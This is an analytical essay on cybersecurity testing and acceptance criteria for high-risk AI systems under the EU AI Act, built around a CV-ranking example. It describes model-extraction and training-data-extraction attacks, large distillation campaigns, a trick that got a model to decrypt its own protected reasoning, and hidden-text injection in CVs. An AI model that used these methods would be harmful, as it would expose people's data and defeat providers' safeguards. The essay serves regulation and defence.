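One reason to include confidentiality in Article 15(5) is that a copy of a model makes other attacks easier, even though copying doesn't change how the original works. AESIA, the Spanish supervisor, warns that an attacker who has extracted a model can use it to prepare evasion or inversion attacks on the original. An applicant with a copy of the CV program could test CVs on it privately before applying, and the real program would record only one ordinary application.

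A copy can also lack the original's protections. An imitation of the CV program might rank people in much the same way, but without the checks on hidden text or the recruiter who reads a sample. The loss of a trade secret is a weaker reason to prevent copying under the AI Act, which is mainly about health, safety and fundamental rights.

Leaked training data harms people who may never have used the system. If someone finds out that a nurse's old CV was among the training records from a rival hospital, they know that she applied there, which she might not want her current employer to learn. In one of AESIA's worked examples, the provider of a system for granting public aid treated membership inference as a relevant risk even though it had trained the system on ten years of anonymised decisions.

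### What researchers got out of deployed models

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that recovered the final layer of two models that OpenAI sold access to, Ada and Babbage, for under 20 dollars in queries. That layer turns h internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. There are tens of thousands of scores, but because they all come from h numbers, they can vary in only h independent ways. The researchers collected lists of scores until each new list was a weighted combination of earlier ones. The number of independent lists gave them h, which was 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage. The same lists let them reconstruct the layer, apart from an ambiguity that the outputs cannot resolve. The attack did not recover the other layers. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response.

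Training text has leaked too. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. After a while it stopped repeating the word and sometimes produced passages from its training data, including real people's contact details. About 200 dollars of queries yielded more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages. Ordinary prompts had extracted very little, so a provider that tested only with them would have thought the model safe.

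### Copying on an industrial scale

The largest reported cases of extraction use distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers also do this legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying its Claude models without permission by collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

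In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million Claude responses, as Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Anthropic returned to the subject in September in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). By then it was accusing seven labs, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), and the figure for Alibaba was 151 million queries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude*.

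OpenAI had a similar case in July. The attackers wanted the model's protected reasoning, which OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes as the model's internal record for working through a task. Users receive this record only in encrypted form. According to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026), the attackers copied the encrypted record from one conversation and asked the model in another to decrypt it and write it out. They did not break the encryption or enter a database.

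The evidence that models were copied is stronger than the evidence of who copied them. Anthropic based its February accusations on network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, matching observations by other companies, but it also uses the accusations to argue for export controls on chips. OpenAI attributed the core of the July campaign to people working for Moonshot but, as Johnson points out, gave no technical evidence.

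It is also hard to say how much the copiers gained. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that the benefits vary widely. Distillation can greatly help a lab that has no training process of its own for a particular skill, but most of it is fairly harmless work, such as cleaning up existing data. The number of queries is therefore a poor measure of the damage.

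### Measures under Clause 10.4

Clause 10.4 covers confidentiality attacks in two to three pages, but only its five headings are free to read. AESIA's guide and the two companies' defences show what the text under those headings could include.

As a preventive measure, AESIA recommends limiting queries from each network address, user or device. The limit has to be very low to stop a coordinated campaign. Anthropic's February figures average about 670 exchanges per account. In OpenAI's case, 4,000 users sent 16,000 prompts in two days, an average of four each, which is fewer than many honest customers send in a morning.

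Less detailed outputs may do more. AESIA suggests rounding results or adding statistical noise to them, and OpenAI and Anthropic now guard their models' reasoning more closely. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes combining model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports an internal test in which attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) puts the reduction in harvested data at around 90 to 99%. That figure counts reasoning tokens, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), so a copier can still train on the visible answers.

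How much a 0.2% success rate helps an attacker depends on what the attacker wants. If 15,000 accounts made one attempt each at that rate, they would extract about 30 pieces of reasoning, which are nearly useless for training a model. But if the secret is one person's medical history, a single success is enough to expose it.

A single prompt is not enough to detect someone copying a model. Anthropic gives the example of a request for a data analysis with transparent reasoning, which any customer might send. The request becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic also runs a classifier that looks for attempts to extract reasoning, for instance by asking for it in another language. The classifier wrongly stops fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, according to 许 in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on the Chinese financial site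 Wallstreetcn. At that rate, it could still stop up to 1,000 legitimate requests in every million.

**Respond.** As with evasion, the provider can slow down or block the source. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after an attack began. But new accounts replace them, and one reseller ran more than 20,000 at once. Anthropic has therefore made repeated attempts more expensive by tightening limits on persistent accounts and, since 24 September, charging for requests that its safeguards block.

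**Resolve.** OpenAI fixed the fault that let users decrypt reasoning in a second conversation. The CV company could rewrite a leaked prompt or retrain the model without the leaked records, but neither would undo the leak.

A watermark is a faint statistical pattern in a model's outputs. A model trained on enough of those outputs may pick up the pattern, which gives the provider evidence of copying but does not prevent it. Rewording the outputs can weaken the watermark. Watermarking also requires outputs that can be changed without making them wrong. The CV program has little scope for this, because a developer who hides a pattern in a ranking has to put some applicants in the wrong order.

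Most of this depends on the provider running the system. The CV company does not run its system, so it cannot compare one customer's traffic with another's and would have to build the limits and alerts into the product. A narrow model may also be easier to copy than Claude, since an imitator needs to learn only one task.

### Differential privacy

Query limits make an attack slower. Differential privacy limits what the attacker can learn about any one person, however many queries the attacker makes. It is a property of the training procedure, M. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains a certain person's record and the other does not. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

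Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. Suppose ε is 1 and δ is zero. If the trained program would have some telltale feature with a probability of 10% without the nurse's CV, the probability with her CV is at most 2.72 times as high, or about 27%.

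The formula also limits membership inference. For an attacker who starts out thinking it equally likely that the CV was or was not in the data, these are the highest possible levels of confidence afterwards, with δ at zero:

| ε | e^ε | Attacker's highest possible confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 88.1% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

These are upper limits, and real attacks are usually much less successful. At ε = 8, though, the mathematical guarantee is almost worthless on its own, so the provider has to rely on tests.

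The usual method limits how far each example can move the model's parameters during training and then adds random noise, which lowers accuracy. *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (De, Berrada and colleagues, 2022) reached 81.4% on the CIFAR-10 photographs at ε = 8 without extra training data, compared with 94.78% for the ordinary model in the RobustBench ranking. Accuracy fell less when the method was used to fine-tune a model that had already learned from other pictures. On ImageNet that approach came within 4.3 percentage points of the best non-private result at the time, but the privacy guarantee covered only the fine-tuning data. The CV company is in a similar position and could protect the old CVs this way. However, the noise hides whatever is peculiar to a few records, so the program would probably get worse at judging unusual careers.

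AESIA recommends differential privacy and one version of it, PATE. In PATE, the provider splits the data among many "teacher" models, adds noise to their votes and trains the final model on the result, so one person's record can affect only one teacher. The guide sets no value for ε. In the public aid example, the provider also enlarges its dataset by injecting noise, but this gives no privacy guarantee unless someone has calculated how much noise is needed.

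An assessor who finds "differential privacy" in the technical documentation should ask for ε, δ and the definition of a record. If one applicant's CV appears three times and the company treated each copy as a separate record with ε = 1, that applicant's real ε is 3. Differential privacy does not protect against model extraction, because someone copying a model wants the general pattern, which the training is designed to preserve.

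### Membership inference and Clause 11.6

Clause 11.6, "Confidentiality testing", takes up less than a page. One obvious test is to attack the system with membership inference, which tries to determine whether a given text was in the training data, but an attack that does poorly is hard to interpret. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan, Suri and colleagues tried several such attacks on language models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. In most settings the attacks barely beat guessing. Some apparent successes arose because the texts from outside the training data were more recent, so the attack was partly detecting their age.

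Stronger attacks do somewhat better. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained many reference models, some with a given text and some without it, to see how the text changes a model. Their attack scored below 0.7 in realistic conditions, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

These findings give the CV company little reassurance, because both papers are about initial training, in which a model processes an enormous amount of text, most of it only once or a few times. Fine-tuning on a few thousand CVs, perhaps several times over, leaves a stronger trace of each CV.

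An average score can also hide the danger to a few people. Suppose 1% of the people an attacker checks were in the data. If a test flags 60% of them and 40% of everyone else, only about 1.5% of the people it flags were in the data. A stricter test might flag 2% of those in the data and 0.01% of everyone else, in which case about two-thirds of the people it flags were in the data. A useful report would therefore give the share of records the attack finds when false alarms are very rare.

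The company could test for memorised text by planting invented CVs, each with a unique made-up phone number, in a copy of its fine-tuning data. Testers would then try to extract the numbers with both ordinary and strange prompts. To test for model extraction, they could train an imitation on the program's answers and record how often it agrees with the original after 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 queries. The queries should be spread over many accounts, as they were in the campaigns of 2026.

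### Explanations help attackers too

Revealing less about a model helps protect it, but the AI Act requires providers and deployers to disclose some information. Under Article 13, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, including many hiring decisions. If an employer tells a rejected applicant that too little management experience lowered their score, that information is useful to an honest applicant but also to someone trying to reconstruct the scoring.

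AESIA's guide contains the same conflict. It lists model outputs that reveal too much information as a vulnerability, but it also recommends attaching a confidence level to every result so that users notice suspicious inputs. Exact confidence levels are very useful for model extraction and membership inference.

O'Shei objects to hiding a model's reasoning because users pay for it and need it to trace what an autonomous system is doing. The reasoning often gives the first sign that something is going wrong, and without it a faulty process may run for longer before anyone notices. Showing summaries instead also only partly prevents copying. 许 reports that in Anthropic's own evaluation, a model trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, while one trained on summaries still scored 71.8%.

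For high-risk systems, a provider can ease the conflict by varying how much detail each person gets. The recruiter could see the passages in the CV that affected the ranking and a confidence level of high, medium or low. The assessor could see the exact scores under a duty of confidentiality. Applicants could get the main reasons once the round is over, when they can no longer use them to adjust the same application. They could still use them for the next job, but the provider has to accept that because honest applicants have a right to the same explanation.

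## Whether the draft says what counts as secure enough

Most tests for poisoning, manipulated inputs and leaks produce a number, such as the share of doctored CVs that rise in the ranking, and someone has to decide whether that number is good enough. According to its scope, CEN-CENELEC's draft is meant to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure "adequately achieves a given vulnerability-related goal".

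Suppose the company behind the CV-ranking program aims for hidden text to change the ranking in fewer than 5% of attempts. Two laboratories could agree that the program meets this goal, and in that sense the criterion is objective, but their agreement would not show that 5% is low enough to be fair to honest applicants. Article 15(5) does not settle this either. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) found the required level of cybersecurity unclear and wanted the standards to define it.

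### What Clause 11 contains

Clause 11, "Verification and testing requirements", is about four pages long, and only its headings are free to read. After some general requirements, Clause 11.2 covers "Life cycle triggers", meaning the events after which a provider must test.

The AI Act suggests some triggers for testing. According to *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026), the Act deals with systems that change over time through an assessment before sale, monitoring afterwards and a check on "substantial modifications". The CV company would therefore test before the first sale, and again after fine-tuning the model on new hiring decisions or switching to another language model. It should also test when researchers publish a new way to hide text, a case that a list of triggers covering only changes to the system would miss.

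Clause 11.3 introduces the types of test, and the next five subclauses cover one type each. Three of them cover poisoning, adversarial inputs and confidentiality, and Clause 11.7 probably covers model flaws. One suitable method is metamorphic testing, which *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) lists among the ways to test robustness. The tester changes an input in a meaningful way and checks whether this has the expected effect on the output. For instance, a CV padded with repeated keywords should get the same score as the original, and the tester can check this without knowing the correct score for either CV.

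Clause 11.8 covers composite and red-team testing. A composite test presumably combines several attacks. This matters because a system can pass a separate test for each attack and still fail when they are combined. The CV program, for example, might pass the extraction test because imitations agree with it only 70% of the time, and pass the injection test because hidden text chosen at random rarely works. It could still fail against an applicant who uses an imitation to choose the hidden text.

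Clause 11.9, "Acceptance criteria", is the likeliest place for a pass mark. In the German edition of CEN-CENELEC's draft, it shares a page with Clause 11.8 and the first three subclauses of Clause 12, so it can hardly be longer than a few paragraphs. That is too short for a table of limits for different kinds of system. A single limit for all systems would fit but would be hard to defend, so the provider most likely has to set its own criteria, perhaps under some conditions.

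Comments from the public enquiry could show whether national bodies objected to this. The British portal showed no comments, and neither did the Lithuanian page for CEN-CENELEC's draft as of June, about halfway through a comment period that ran from 15 May to 14 July.

### The case for fixed limits

If the standard set a limit, an employer could compare two CV programs. Under the current draft, it would learn little from the fact that both had passed tests their makers designed. An authority could repeat a test and compare the result with the published limit, without first arguing about what the provider should have aimed for. A small company would know when it had done enough, and providers could not choose a limit that their product already meets.

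*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) breaks the Act's requirements, including those in Article 15, down into controls, which examine processes and documents, and tests, which examine how a system behaves. For robustness to attacks, the only check it lists is whether the provider conducts red teaming to uncover vulnerabilities. If that check is read literally, a company would pass even if its red team succeeded every time. The paper does not present its list as exhaustive, and an assessor could add a limit on how often attacks may succeed.

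*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) has a more demanding checklist for systems much like the CV program. Its questions cover which quantitative indicators the provider used for cybersecurity, which thresholds on them count as appropriate, and whether the security measures affect the Act's other requirements. The questions are useful, but the provider answers all of them itself.

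### The case for limits set by the provider

Tamponi and colleagues argue that robustness means little until someone specifies what has to stay stable and against which changes. They compare two studies of medical image classifiers. In the kidney cancer study, researchers tested the model against six kinds of deliberate attack, each at three strengths. In the tuberculosis study, researchers trained a model on chest X-rays from China and tested it on American ones, because their concern was a change of population. A limit on successful attacks would be central to judging the first system but almost no help in judging the second.

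The harm from a successful attack varies too. If a graduate recruitment round has about twenty hidden-text attempts and 1% of them work, one applicant benefits every five rounds on average. An employer might reasonably accept that. The same rate would be alarming in a power network, where a single successful attack could cause a blackout.

Fixed limits also become outdated. A limit of 1% is meaningful only for a particular set of attacks, and Tamponi and colleagues warn that benchmarks can become obsolete within months. In 2030, a provider could still meet the limit for attacks from 2027 and have no protection against newer ones.

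They propose standards in layers. A general standard would set principles and terms, and standards for particular domains would name the relevant risks and guide the choice of tests. The standards bodies would also keep a repository of methods and benchmarks, and providers could propose additions. A standard for recruitment software could then require tests for hidden text and padded CVs and set a limit for each. This is probably the best way to set sensible fixed limits, but it would require many more standards from bodies that have struggled to finish the general ones.

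The Joint Research Centre (JRC) took a middle position in its 2024 brief, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*. It says that nobody can prescribe security measures in advance for every AI system, but a standard can set specific security objectives and define how tests should verify them. On accuracy, the JRC accepts that standards may not be able to set thresholds for every system, and says they should instead ensure that providers can show that the thresholds they choose are appropriate. The same approach would work for security, though Tamponi and colleagues doubt that standards can be both as general and as clear as the JRC wants.

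Article 9(8) of the Act supports the same conclusion. It requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. A provider therefore needs a threshold whatever Clause 11.9 contains, but the standard can constrain how the provider chooses it.

### What 300 failed attacks prove

Suppose the CV company decides that hidden text may succeed in at most 1% of attempts. Its testers draw 300 attacks at random from a large collection, and all 300 fail. If the true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

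(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or 0.99%

Statisticians approximate this with the "rule of three". After n failures and no successes, the upper bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

The company has only just met its limit. One success in the 300 attempts would have raised the bound to about 1.6%, and the company would then have needed 473 attempts in total to show a rate below 1%.

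The company might then be tempted to run the test again. If the true success rate is exactly 1%, a batch of 300 attempts has a 4.9% chance of containing no successes. A company that runs ten such batches and reports only the best has about a 40% chance of showing a result with no successes. An assessor therefore needs to know how many attempts the company planned and what happened in every batch.

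The attempts also have to be independent. If the 300 attacks are different wordings of ten basic tricks, and all the wordings of a trick succeed or fail together, the company has in effect run only ten tests, and the upper bound is 26%.

Even a perfectly run test is weak evidence of how a program will hold up against an attacker who adapts. If there are 1,000 ways to hide text in a CV and the program blocks all but five, testers who try 300 different ways at random have about a 17% chance of missing all five. They would then report a success rate below 1%, correctly, because a method picked at random works 0.5% of the time. But an applicant with a copy of the program can try the methods one after another until one works, which takes about 167 attempts on average, and then use that method on the real program, where it works every time.

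Increasing the sample to 3,000 would help only with attacks already in the collection. For an attacker who adapts, a better criterion is how much effort it takes to succeed. The company could require that a skilled team that knows the defences fail to manipulate the ranking in, say, twenty working days. This test doesn't produce a percentage, and another team might do better, but it is closer to what a determined applicant would do. A sensible acceptance criterion would set both a maximum success rate for known attacks and a minimum effort for new ones.

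### Whether objective criteria leave room for alternatives

Principle 3 lets a provider replace a technique that it cannot reasonably attain. This is compatible with objective criteria as long as they apply to results. One maker of CV programs might train its model on manipulated CVs, while another rents a model and strips out invisible text before the CV reaches it. Both can be tested with the same attacks and held to the same limit, whichever technique they used.

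The two promises conflict when the alternative cannot go through the same test. A company that rents its model cannot scan the model's files for a backdoor. It could get the supplier to promise by contract to check the training data, but nobody can compare a contract with the result of a scan. The assessor must then rely on the provider's reasons alone. Objective criteria are therefore much more realistic for hidden text than for poisoned components.

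Without fixing any numbers, Clause 11.9 could still narrow the provider's choice considerably. It could require the provider to:

- set the limit before testing and justify it by the harm to the people affected, including those who never use the system;
- record where the attacks came from, how many there were and what the testers knew about the defences;
- report every run, including those the system failed;
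- decide in advance what follows from a failure, such as a repair and a new test or a restriction on the system's use.

A provider could still choose a lenient limit under these rules, but it would have to defend that limit in writing.

### What the provider has to document

Clause 12 covers documentation in about three pages. It starts with general requirements, followed by six subclauses, whose headings are free to read. The right-hand column shows what the CV company might write under each heading.

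| Subclause | Possible entry for the CV program |
|---|---|
| 12.2 Relevant circumstances | Applicants write the text that the model judges; in a busy round, recruiters read only the top fifty CVs |
| 12.3 Vulnerabilities | The model receives CVs and its own instructions as one text |
| 12.4 Threats | An applicant hides text; an insider at a customer adds false hiring records |
| 12.5 Cybersecurity risks | How likely each attack is, whom it harms, and why the company accepts the remaining risk |
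| 12.6 Technical measures and testing | The filter for invisible text, the limit of 1%, the 300 attacks and all the results |
| 12.7 Instructions for use | What the employer has to configure, watch and report |

The reasons for using an alternative technique would also belong here. Annex IV of the Act, which lists the required contents of the technical documentation, calls for test reports dated and signed by the responsible people. If the limit is dated too, an assessor can check that the company chose it before seeing the results.

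A provider may have to be more specific in the instructions for use than Clause 11.9 requires. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that providers must tell deployers what level of cybersecurity to expect, which metrics apply and which foreseeable conditions could affect the system. An employer can do little with the statement that a program has "a high level of security", and would be helped more by knowing that 300 attacks with hidden text failed but that nobody has tested CVs submitted as scanned images.

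### How the Spanish guide handles proof

AESIA published its guide in December 2025 to help companies until the harmonised standards are ready. Its method resembles the draft's. The provider lists the system's assets and the people who work with them, identifies each asset's vulnerabilities, applies security controls and regularly reviews whether they work. The technical documentation must contain the cybersecurity plan, these lists, and the parameters the provider uses to measure and monitor security. A separate questionnaire lets the provider assess itself.

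The guide is more concrete about when to test than the draft's free text is. In its attendance-camera example, the provider runs automated scans on every new release and whenever it adds training data. It also reviews security internally every quarter and has an outside audit every year. In the public aid example, a red team writes automated attacks that run again each time the developers change the model. The company behind the CV program could copy either arrangement. Neither is compulsory, and the guide leaves the minimum frequency of audits to the provider.

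AESIA also wants indicators with clearly defined thresholds, shown on a dashboard that the deployer can read. The thresholds signal when someone should investigate a possible fault, attack or decline in performance, but they don't establish that the system was secure enough to sell. The guide's minimum set of indicators covers accuracy, robustness and the training data, but it doesn't specify a success rate for attacks or a value for any threshold.

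A provider that follows the guide can therefore prove that it looked for weaknesses and did something about each one it found. Two providers could do this equally carefully and end up with very different levels of protection. The same will be true of the European standard unless Clause 11.9 is stricter than its length suggests.

The guide advises providers to list the system's vulnerabilities in the user manual, with the control for each. An employer needs some of this information to run the program safely, but describing exactly how the filter finds hidden text would help anyone trying to get past the filter. The company could put the employer's tasks in the manual and keep the details of the filter in the technical documentation, which authorities can request.

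### Who judges the evidence

For most high-risk systems, the provider is the first to judge conformity and has to demonstrate it through extensive technical documentation, as *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) explains. Under internal control, the CV company checks its quality management system, examines its own documentation against the requirements and confirms that its development process matches that documentation. It can then put the program on sale without an outsider agreeing that 1% was a suitable limit.

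For some systems, a notified body must examine the provider's documentation and can ask for more evidence or further tests. If it finds the provider's tests unsatisfactory, it must carry out adequate ones itself. This is a much stronger check on a lenient limit, because a specialist who has seen many systems can ask why this provider accepts more successful attacks than others do.

For biometric systems, the standard also affects who assesses compliance. Under Article 43(1), a provider may choose to assess itself through internal control if it has applied harmonised standards that cover the requirements. If it has applied them only in part, or none exist, it must use a notified body. A vague Clause 11.9 would matter more here than for the CV program, because a provider of face recognition could set its own limit, declare that it had met it and avoid outside assessment. It is also unclear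 whether a provider that relies on Principle 3 has applied the standard in full. If it has, it can replace a technique it finds too difficult and still assess itself.

Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products already on sale, can demand the documentation, which the provider must keep for ten years, and the datasets used for training and testing. They can also ask for the source code if they need it to assess conformity and if tests and documents have not been enough. For example, if rejected applicants complained that hidden text was distorting a ranking, an authority could run its own attacks on the program and find that 8% succeed.

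If Clause 11.9 set a limit of 1%, the authority could show that the program did not meet the standard, and the provider would lose the presumption of conformity. If instead the provider had set its own limit of 10% and followed the prescribed steps, the program would still meet the standard. The authority would then have to prove that 10% was not appropriate under the Act, with no agreed figure to compare it with.
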